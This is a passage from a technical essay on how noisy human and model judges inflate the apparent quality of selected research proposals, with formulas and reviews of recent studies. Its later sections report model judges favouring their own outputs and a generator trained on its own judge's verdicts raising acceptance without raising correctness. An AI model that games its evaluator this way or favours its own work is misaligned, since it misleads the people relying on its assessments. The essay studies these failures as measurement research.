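If the judge is noisier about some candidates than others, no single h² fits them all, and a high score on a noisy candidate needs a larger discount. Independence can fail because candidates resemble one another, as in Wen and colleagues' pool of research ideas, or because the judge repeats a mistake across them. In an extreme case, a pool of 1,000 might contain only 20 ideas, each worded 50 ways, with every wording of an idea having the same true value and the same error. The bias would then depend on k(20), which is 1.87, instead of k(1,000), which is 3.24.

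The normal formula assumes that true values follow a bell curve, and in Hu and Tang's experiments they didn't. A language model wrote up to four new versions of an instruction at a time. Hu and Tang picked the best version on one set of questions and measured how much of its advantage over the average version remained on other questions. When they used 16 questions for the selection, between 1% and 51% remained, depending on the models and the task. The normal formula's predictions of this share were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for a version that used the actual distribution of effects.

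The normal formula overstated reliability where true effects had heavy tails and occasional rewrites were catastrophically bad. Such failures increase s, and therefore the calculated h², but they don't help the judge distinguish among the good candidates. A pool of proposals that included some nonsense would have the same problem.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that, for any set of true values, the average disappointment can't exceed e · √(2 ln N) if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation e. This follows because the winner's error can't be larger than the largest error in the pool. With e = 10 points and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 37 points. If the errors are also normal and independent, the limit falls to k(N) · e, or 32 points, and the average disappointment reaches it only when all the candidates are equally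 good.

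## How well people and models judge research proposals

To use these formulas, a team has to know how reliable its judge is. Some researchers estimate this by comparing a judge's preferences with those of other experienced readers, which is quick but measures only agreement. Others have people or agents carry out the ideas, then compare the earlier scores with the results.

### How far researchers agree

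The study closest to the running example is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers read each set of three and scored the proposals from 1 (typical output from a language model) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose). They had 90 minutes for every five sets, or about six minutes per proposal. They then spent another hour per five sets discussing their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

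Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking two proposals that one researcher had scored differently and checking whether members of the other discussion pair preferred the same one. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it, where guessing would give 50%, so discussion alone did not bring the two pairs closer together. When a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. But the 68% covers only the minority of judgments that researchers felt sure of, and it rests on 58 comparisons, compared with 328 before any filtering.

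The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of 129 cases, someone had misread the proposal, both readers had found it confusing, or one didn't know of earlier work. More time and information could resolve these disagreements. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

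An informal trial in December 2025 had a less encouraging result. The same group generated 40 proposals with a different system. One of the three authors read all 40 and picked three, and the other two chose the best two of those. They entered both in the selection round for a real research programme, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The competing proposals came from professional researchers, so 37th is a respectable rank, but the group had also chosen the last-placed proposal as one of the best two of its 40.

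Readers are also inconsistent in their own ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers didn't know that an idea would recur. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard error of one rating was 1.6 points, so even a four-point change in one person's rating could be chance. The standard error doesn't include mistakes that a reader makes both times, because those don't change the rating.

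Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as drift in scientists' standards, but the evidence for a common drift is weak. The second ratings averaged 0.44 points higher than the first, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to 1.01. They also fitted a model judge to the first ratings and had it pick six ideas for each researcher from a pool of 100. These picks seemed better than the earlier ones until they subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea. Because that correction is so uncertain, the results don't clearly show whether the picks had improved.

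### From agreement to correlation

The formulas for gain and disappointment need a correlation, not a percentage. The normal model's rule for pairs, already used above for two judges of machine learning programs, converts one into the other:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or equivalently r = sin(π · (accuracy − 1/2)).

To see why, take two candidates at random. Let X be the difference between their true values and Y the difference between their scores, each divided by its standard deviation. The judge is right when X and Y have the same sign. If their correlation is r, then Y = r·X + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is a standard normal draw independent of X. The point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X and Y have opposite signs in two wedges of the plane, each with an angle of arccos(r), so the judge is wrong with probability arccos(r)/π and right with probability 1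 − arccos(r)/π.

The same formula works for the agreement between any two judges, with r as the correlation between their scores.

| Comparison in TASTE | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, same question, before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 0.09 |
| Two researchers, same question, after discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers, different questions, after discussion, strong confidence | 64% | 0.43 |
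| Label and another researcher, 92 benchmark pairs | 77% | 0.75 |
| Label and best model, 92 benchmark pairs | 60% | 0.31 |

The correlations for the 92 benchmark pairs are higher than they would be for ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues filtered the pairs. They kept a pair only if the researcher who supplied the label was strongly confident in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. The formula assumes random pairs, and any judge with some skill does better on pairs that are far apart.

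The distribution of ratings allows a rough correction. Ratings across the whole dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.94, so the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.3, and a two-point gap is about 1.5 times that. For pairs this far apart, the normal model gives 77% agreement when the correlation is 0.44 and 60% when it is 0.17. The researchers' correlation of 0.44 is close to the 0.43 obtained by dropping the two-point rule and comparing proposals written for different questions.

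The 77% is also uncertain. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and a few proposals appear in many pairs. Baig and colleagues removed some pairs to limit this, but the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they removed.

Another adjustment goes the opposite way, because a researcher's rating also contains error, which makes it harder to agree with than the true value. Suppose two equally reliable researchers each report the true value plus an independent error. Their ratings have covariance s² and each has variance s² + e², so the correlation between them is h², the square of each rating's correlation with true value. If h² is 0.44, each researcher's correlation with true value is √0.44, or 0.66. A model's correlation with a researcher's rating is the product of the two judges' correlations with true value, so the model's 0.17 becomes 0.17/0.66,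 or about 0.26. By this estimate, a researcher who had discussed the proposals and felt confident about them would achieve about two thirds of the best available gain, and the best model about a quarter. For the unfiltered judgments, an h² of 0.09 gives a correlation with true value of 0.3, but the data are also compatible with zero.

Because the labels are preferences, not outcomes, "true value" here means only what the researchers' opinions have in common. If safety researchers as a group overrate a fashionable line of work, two of them will agree about it but both will be wrong. The correlation between their opinions and how much a proposal would actually be worth is then lower than 0.66.

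### Models on the same proposals

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. They showed each model every pair in both orders, with and without the research question, and averaged its stated probabilities to determine its answer. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5.

Even the best model's 60% may be partly due to selection. A model that flipped a coin for each of 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best of 19 such models would average almost 60%. The actual scores have a similar standard deviation, 5.1 points. This comparison is rough because all the models answered the same questions and the pairs overlap. The rise in Fable 5's accuracy, from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, is some evidence of real skill. When it scored proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose similarly, from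 46% to 58%.

The models' answers were often unstable. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the stated probability by 25 percentage points on average for the least stable model. For some models, repeating the question in the same order moved it almost as much. Averaging answers removes part of this noise, but not a preference that stays the same each time.

When comparing proposals written for the same research question, models tended to favour whichever answered it more directly, although their instructions told them not to. This preference matters a great deal to the team in the running example, whose 1,000 proposals all answer the same request. With the research questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions but on only 31% of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Most of the other models also scored below 50% on the same-question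 pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of them, so the pairs weren't especially difficult for people.

The benchmark may also understate how well models could judge an unsorted pool, because models had already done some of the sorting. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals. A model grader kept 20 of them, and an agent picked three of those, partly because they resembled human-written proposals. A model judge then chose the best of ten rewrites of each. These steps probably removed many of the differences that a model can easily see. Among 1,000 unsorted proposals, a model might at least recognise the weakest.

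Models match experts more often when the pool of proposals is more varied. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons of proposals from 14 models and from five agent systems, each built on two different models. The best of 14 model judges, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the experts' overall preference 72.6% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o, matched it 59.5% of the time. Guessing would match it 50.6% of the time. Ties count as half a match, so the conversion formula doesn't apply to these figures.

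Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't yet reliably reproduce expert preferences. But when two experts judged the same pair, they agreed only 56.8% of the time. A model can match an expert more often than another expert does if it captures the preferences experts share and its judgments are less noisy. In one respect, the task was easier than choosing among 1,000 proposals from a single capable generator, because judges could rely on obvious differences between systems. The weakest systems wrote proposals that read like abstracts, while the strongest supplied formulas, algorithms and experimental plans. On feasibility, which is less obvious from the text, the best of the 14 judges agreed with experts 64.6% of the time, and 11 stayed below 60%.

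### Forecasts checked against experiments

Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem of preferences by testing the ideas. They took a middling solution from each of eight past machine learning competitions and had three models propose and program a total of 288 changes. Five models then forecast the new score for each change. They were given the existing code, the idea and the exact edits, which is more than a written proposal usually offers. Excluding failed runs and unusable forecasts left 269 ideas. The researchers expressed both forecast and actual score changes in standard deviations of the actual changes in that competition.

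| Forecaster | R² | Rise in forecast per unit of outcome | Rise in outcome per unit of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. All five models' forecasts appear too conservative compared with the outcomes, Kimi K3's most of all. Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimates large changes.

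Someone choosing among ideas, however, knows the forecasts and not the outcomes. The relevant question is how much the outcome rises for each unit of forecast, which is a different slope:

rise in forecast per unit of outcome = covariance / variance of outcomes

rise in outcome per unit of forecast = covariance / variance of forecasts

The product of the two slopes is the squared covariance divided by both variances, which is R². The slope of outcomes on forecasts, which is the one needed for choosing, is therefore R² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report. It is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, for Opus 5.5 and 0.13/0.21, or 0.62, for Kimi K3. If Opus 5.5 forecasts that one idea will do two units better than another, the expected difference is about 1.6 units. For Kimi K3 it is about 1.2. Both models' forecasts therefore overstate the expected differences between ideas, even though the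 forecasts vary less than the outcomes do.

Some of the timidity comes from chance in the experiments. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so luck in training adds to the variance of the outcomes. This lowers R² and the slope in the middle column by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, and the figures of 0.80 and 0.62 need no correction for this luck.

These figures depend on the spread of outcomes, which was wider because some ideas were meant to worsen the score. If the outcomes varied half as much and the noise in Opus 5.5's forecasts stayed the same, R² would fall to 0.19. The outcome would then rise by only 0.32 for each unit of forecast, so a team that relied on the forecasts would get about a third of the advantage it expected.

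Reliability also varied between competitions. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Even within machine learning, reliability on one kind of problem is a poor predictor of reliability on another.

A judge can also learn from past results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of published ideas with their scores on public leaderboards, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of the pairs. It picked the better idea in 77.1% of the remaining pairs, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. These accuracies convert to correlations of 0.75 and 0.34, which are somewhat too high because the dataset leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores. All the ideas had done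 well enough for someone to report them, so the test contains few outright failures. In principle, a team could train a judge of safety proposals the same way, but it would need a large record of past proposals with agreed results.

### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the most direct test of proposal scores. It used research ideas about language models from the team's earlier study, some written by researchers and some by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In that study, the agent generated thousands of short ideas and a model ranked them by comparing pairs, so the AI ideas came from near the top of a large pool. Expert reviewers then scored the written ideas from 1 to 10.

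For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. Each researcher chose a topic, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned them an idea on it without revealing whether the agent or a person had written it. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers blind, with four or five reviews for each.

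| Ideas and criterion | Score before | Score after | Change | Correlation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | −0.09 |
| AI, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.17 |
| Human, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 0.16 |
| Human, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones as written proposals and lower afterwards, although the later difference could be due to chance. The drop in score was significantly larger for the AI ideas, in the statistical sense.

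The fall of almost two points isn't a pure case of the optimizer's curse, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random instead of choosing those with high review scores. An idea that reviewers had underrated was as likely to be carried out as one they had overrated. If the reviewers' errors had averaged zero, the expected average score would not have fallen. The fall must therefore come mostly from systematic error, or from reviewers holding papers to a stricter standard than proposals. The results for human ideas suggest that the stricter standard accounts for some of it, since their overall score fell by 0.63 points while their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly moved. That leaves about 1.35 points specific to the AI ideas.

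Selection may still have contributed to those 1.35 points through the model that ranked the agent's ideas. If that model and the human reviewers were impressed by the same superficial qualities, it would have favored ideas that the reviewers also tended to overrate. To measure this, someone would have to carry out a sample of low-ranked ideas as well.

The reviewers' comments also point to a simpler cause. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Those who reviewed the papers could see the results, and also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing requirements. Some of the AI proposals were also unrealistic. Six promised evaluations by human annotators, which the participants replaced with automatic ones. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

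For a team choosing among ideas, the correlations matter more than the average fall. A correlation of −0.09 means that picking the highest-rated AI idea would have been no better than picking one at random. The team would also have suffered an ordinary optimizer's curse on top of the general fall. But 24 ideas are too few to establish that the scores were worthless. The data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.5 to 0.3, and noise in the later reviews pushes the estimate towards zero.

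The ideas in this study came from an old model and concerned only new ways of prompting. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found a similar contrast between how well proposals read and how well they might work. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them proposals from six models and half research papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. Nobody carried out the proposed research, and the blinding was imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so prejudice against AI-generated work could explain part of the gap.

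Polished writing can also lead a judge to overlook missing evidence. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested this with 26 pairs of ideas, each consisting of the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge shown only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge search for related work did not prevent this.

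## Errors shared by generators, candidates and judges

The formulas so far assume that scoring errors are independent, but errors often have a common cause. A judge that gives higher scores to confident prose overrates every confidently written proposal, and two judges trained on similar text may miss the same flaw. The effect on selection depends on whether the error is shared across the whole pool, within a group of near-copies, among the judges on a panel, or between the generator and the judge.

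### Errors common to the whole pool

A judge that is too optimistic about deception detection as a field might give all 1,000 proposals the same extra points, which inflates the winning score but doesn't change the ranking. A common error can also vary between pools and average zero over many of them. If half of the judge's error variance is common to a pool of 100 candidates with s = 1 and e = 3, only the other half can affect the ranking. The true gain is then 1.07, compared with 0.79 if all the errors were independent, and the average disappointment falls from 7.14 to 4.81. A team with a single pool can't average out its judge's common error. It also can't detect that error from the scores, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change their spread. The error matters when the team compares the winner with something outside the pool, such as a different use of the money.

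The wording of a judge's instructions can cause a large shared error. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, asked model judges whether computer programs were correct and checked their verdicts with tests the judges never saw. Under a strict instruction, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. Under a more balanced instruction, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. The new wording changed nearly all the verdicts from reject to accept, but the judge could still barely tell correct programs from wrong ones.

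### Near-duplicate candidates

In the earlier example of 20 ideas in 50 wordings each, the 1,000 proposals were equivalent to only 20, because the judge made the same error on every wording of an idea. If the judge instead makes an independent error on each wording, every idea gets 50 chances at a lucky score. The table compares four cases with s = 1 and e = 1. The figures for independent errors are approximate.

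| Pool and method | True gain | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different ideas | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 20 ideas in 50 wordings, same error on every wording | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 20 ideas in 50 wordings, independent errors, top score wins | 1.69 | 2.61 |
| 20 ideas in 50 wordings, independent errors, best average wins | 1.85 | 0.04 |

In the third row, the extra wordings improve the choice somewhat, because the best of an idea's 50 scores varies less by chance than a single score. But each idea's best score is on average 2.25 points too high, so the disappointment is larger than in the pool of 1,000 different ideas. Averaging each idea's 50 scores instead removes nearly all the noise, and the team then almost always finds the best of its 20 ideas. A team that can recognise near-duplicates should therefore treat them as repeated readings of one idea. Averaging doesn't remove errors the judge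 makes about the idea itself, though, because they recur in every wording.

### Panels of judges

A team might also ask several judges to score each proposal. Let each of m judges have error variance e², and let r be the correlation between two judges' errors on the same candidate. The variance of the average error adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances and divides by m²:

[m · e² + m(m − 1) · r · e²] / m² = e² · (r + (1 − r)/m).

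When m judges have errors of equal variance and pairwise correlation r, averaging their scores leaves a fraction r + (1 − r)/m of a single judge's error variance. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so at r = 0.6 a panel of any size leaves at least 60% of the variance in place. The panel reduces error variance as much as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent judges would, a number that approaches 1/r as the panel grows, or about 1.67 at r = 0.6.

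The last two columns below show the formula's results for nine judges choosing among 100 candidates, with s = 1 and e = 3. With a single judge, the true gain would be 0.79 and the disappointment 7.14.

| Error correlation r | Error variance left, 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges | True gain, 9 judges | Disappointment, 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 0% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
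| 0.2 | 47% | 29% | 20% | 1.32 | 3.44 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 47% | 40% | 1.10 | 4.62 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% | 0.96 | 5.58 |

Even a modest correlation between judges' errors removes much of the benefit of adding judges. At r = 0.2, adding eight judges to the first raises the true gain only a little over half as much as it would if their errors were independent.

### How often model judges make the same mistakes

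Measured correlations cover most of the range in the table. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of chatbot replies where the better reply was already known. Its main panel of ten judges used five small models with downloadable weights, each with two styles of prompt. The correlation between two judges' mistakes averaged 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

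More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged about 92% of the 400 pairs correctly, compared with 63% for the small models, but the correlation between the three models' mistakes was 0.56. By the formula, they are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, where their accuracy fell to 71%, the correlation was 0.60. Using judges from different companies did not make their mistakes less correlated. Across six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs of models from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

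These figures describe wrong verdicts on pairs, whereas r describes errors in scores. Two judges can be wrong together without sharing any error, because both tend to slip when the two replies are nearly equal. On the other hand, reducing a score to a verdict throws away information, which weakens the correlation. The normal model can account for both effects. If each judge is wrong with probability p and both are wrong with probability p₂, they disagree with probability 2(p − p₂). By the rule for pairs, the correlation between their scores is then cos(2π(p − p₂)). Call it R. A part of R equal to h² arises because both judges track true value, and what remains gives

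r = (R − h²)/(1 − h²).

For the small models, r is about 0.24. For the three leading models, it is about 0.67 on the first dataset and 0.79 on the second. The conversion is rough because benchmark pairs aren't random draws from a pool. If r is 0.67, a panel of such judges, of any size, could remove at most a third of the error variance.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. Each item asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the models were graded against the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, and the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the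 time. The panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on these items, and it was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two similar datasets.

Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. That limit assumes that any further judge would share as many mistakes as these nine do, but Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model's mistakes and a small model's. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. However, the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their own. The small models made many more mistakes than the leading ones. On the second dataset, where the leading models were hardly more accurate than the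 small ones, the enlarged panel did best.

Different types of judge may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper specialised models for applying a marking scheme. The vendor of one specialised model warns that it may read negation too literally. Language models told to watch for this still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. This could be due to shared training or to unstated conventions among the human raters, in which case some of the "errors" would be mistakes in the labels.

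In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five models and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The correlation between two models' scores for how acceptable the language was was 0.36, the same as between two people's, but the correlation between a model's scores and a person's was only 0.21. The models' scores shared some influence that mattered less in the people's scores. When the criterion was whether an answer met checkable requirements, the correlation between models and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people.

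Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the models' scores and compared the result with the average of two people's scores. For the acceptability of the language, the correlation rose from 0.25 with one model to 0.38 with five, and by extrapolation would level off at 0.40 with more models. A third person's scores correlated at 0.43, so a panel of models falls slightly short of one more human reader on this criterion. On the checkable requirements, two models together did slightly better than the third person.

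### When the judge overrates weak candidates most

A judge can also share errors with the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when one model marks another's answers, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They also understate the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes reject.

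Generators can also adapt to a judge, as when Co-Scientist adds criticisms from earlier reviews to the prompts for new hypotheses. Candidates tailored to the judge's scoring have a positive average error. If all of them gain equally, this is just another common error. But persuasive writing may raise the score of a weak proposal more than that of a strong one, which would score well anyway. In that case, the judge's errors tend to be largest for the proposals with the lowest true values.

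To include this in the normal model, let b be the average error and c the covariance between true value and error. The earlier formulas assumed that both were zero. Since the score is the sum of the true value and the error,

variance of the scores = s² + e² + 2c

covariance of true value and score = s² + c.

The winner's score exceeds the average score by k(N) · √(s² + e² + 2c) on average. For each point of that excess, the expected true value rises by the covariance divided by the variance, (s² + c)/(s² + e² + 2c). Multiplying the two gives

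true gain = k(N) · (s² + c) / √(s² + e² + 2c).

The rest of the excess is error, and the average error b comes on top:

disappointment = b + k(N) · (e² + c) / √(s² + e² + 2c).

The table shows the results for 100 candidates with s = 1, e = 1.5 and b = 0.

| Covariance c | Correlation of value and error | True gain | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 3.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 3.13 |
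| −0.6 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 2.89 |
| −1.0 | −0.67 | 0 | 2.80 |
| −1.2 | −0.80 | −0.54 | 2.86 |

When c goes from 0 to −0.6, the true gain falls by half, but the disappointment falls by only 8%. Disappointment therefore doesn't measure how much a team loses by choosing badly, and a team that tracked it would think its judge had improved slightly. At c = −s², the scores carry no information about merit. Below that, better proposals tend to get lower scores, so the top-scored proposal is on average worse than one picked at random. When c is positive, the judge exaggerates real differences, which improves the ranking but also inflates the winning score.

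A negative covariance between value and error can arise without any attempt to impress the judge. Suppose s = e = 1 and the generator submits only the drafts that the judge scored in the top tenth. Drafts with lower value needed a larger positive error to pass, so the correlation between value and error among the submitted drafts is −0.71. The correlation between score and value falls from 0.71 among all drafts to 0.38 among those submitted. The submitted drafts are better on average, but the same scores are a much poorer guide to which of them is best, and a new judge that makes the same mistakes would add little information.

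Filtering by score can't lower c below −s², because proposals with higher scores still have higher expected value. For c to fall below −s², something would have to add more points to weak proposals than they lose through lack of merit, such as a generator that writes its most persuasive arguments for its worst ideas.

### Self-preference

The most studied error linking generators and judges is self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve. If one model writes all 1,000 proposals and also judges them, favouring them all equally can't change the ranking, so self-preference matters only when the pool includes proposals from other authors. Suppose the judge wrote half of 100 candidates that are equally good on average, and adds one point to each of its own, with s = e = 1. More than 85% of the winners are then the judge's own, which is very unfair to the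 other authors, but the winner's average true gain falls by only about 5%.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The figure ranged from 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because each comparison concerns a single answer, a model can't appear biased merely by writing good answers. Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, so the judges must have been responding to the text itself.

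Scores in points gave a different result. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points fewer than the other models did, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Presumably it marks all answers harshly. A comparison of points mixes this strictness with favouritism, and only favouritism affects a judge's ranking. The outside judges are also the only standard here, because the doctors' review of the answers is incomplete.

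*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using criteria that a computer can check. It measures how often a judge wrongly passes an output that failed a criterion. On programming problems, GPT-5 made this error 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges favoured their own outputs only slightly, and the effect was statistically clear for just two of the 12 judges.

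The factor of 20 may come as much from missed bugs as from favouritism. The bugs left in a capable model's program are the ones it didn't notice while writing, and it will probably miss them again as a judge. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest group. But a program that most judges find easy to assess can still contain a mistake that GPT-5 misses.

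Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a more direct control. When a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor. The judges often voted for the replacement too. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference in four reproduced experiments was no greater than this baseline. Some bias remained, especially in larger models. On mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters supported its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, although this figure comes from only 20 problems. These experiments also used older models than Ansari and colleagues tested.

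This result offers limited reassurance to someone choosing a winner, because a bad proposal that wins when the judge can't assess it does as much harm as one that wins through favouritism. Using another generator would reduce favouritism, but only a more capable judge or a real test can make up for the judge's inability to assess a proposal.

In other studies, the direction of the bias varies. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and others of about equal quality. As a baseline, they subtracted how often each judge consistently chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 31 percentage points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet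 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often. But "equal quality" means similar scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a judge with different standards could seem biased for or against itself when it is only applying those standards. Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for favouritism towards models of the same family and found an effect of at most 0.035 standard deviations.

The evidence closest to research proposals is a null result. Bansal and colleagues tested whether models that had proposed changes to machine learning programs were too optimistic about their own proposals. For each idea, they measured how far a model's forecast exceeded what was usual for that model and compared this with the other four models' forecasts for the same idea. The average excess on a model's own ideas was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This result is hard to reconcile with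 an effect as large as the one in the medical rankings.

A comparison between models can't detect optimism that all of them share, but Bansal and colleagues also had the actual outcomes. Every model's fitted line passed close to zero, so an idea that changed nothing typically got a forecast of about no change. This may differ from the medical study's result because a forecaster must predict a number that an experiment will check, whereas a judge of overall quality can reward a familiar style. The proposals for detecting deception are more like the medical answers in this respect.

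### Selecting and training against a model judge

Zhou measured how the winner's score changes as a pool grows. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged its own programs. The gap for a pool of k programs is the share of selected programs that the judge accepted minus the share that passed hidden tests. This gap is the average disappointment when a score can only be pass or fail.

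The gap between the share of selected programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.588 with 16. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%, while the share that the judge accepted rose from about 47% to 88%, because the judge had to accept only one of the 16 programs and usually did. A larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, reduced the gap for 16 programs to 0.378.

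The small judge had some skill. In a separate audit of single programs, it accepted 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones, which would raise the share of correct programs from 30% overall to about 46% among those it accepted. Much of that skill probably lay in telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among 16 solutions to the same problem. Landesberg's chatbot replies showed the same difference between judging across prompts and choosing among replies to one prompt. And if all 16 programs for a problem were wrong, even a perfect judge could not have found a good one, so the judge's errors don't entirely explain the flat pass rate.

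When the judges had to write their own solution before comparing it with the candidate, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for the larger, more capable judge but rose to 0.637 for the small one, because most of the small judge's solutions were wrong. It is unclear how to apply this method to a research proposal, which has no single right answer for the judge to work out first.

Training a generator on a judge's verdicts goes further than selection because it changes the candidates. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because the model had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap between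 acceptance rate and accuracy after training was only 9 percentage points.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the acceptance rates give the covariance c directly. If a share p of answers is correct, the variance of true value is s² = p(1 − p). The covariance of value and score is the same quantity times the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Since that covariance is s² + c,

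(s² + c)/s² = acceptance rate of right answers − acceptance rate of wrong answers.

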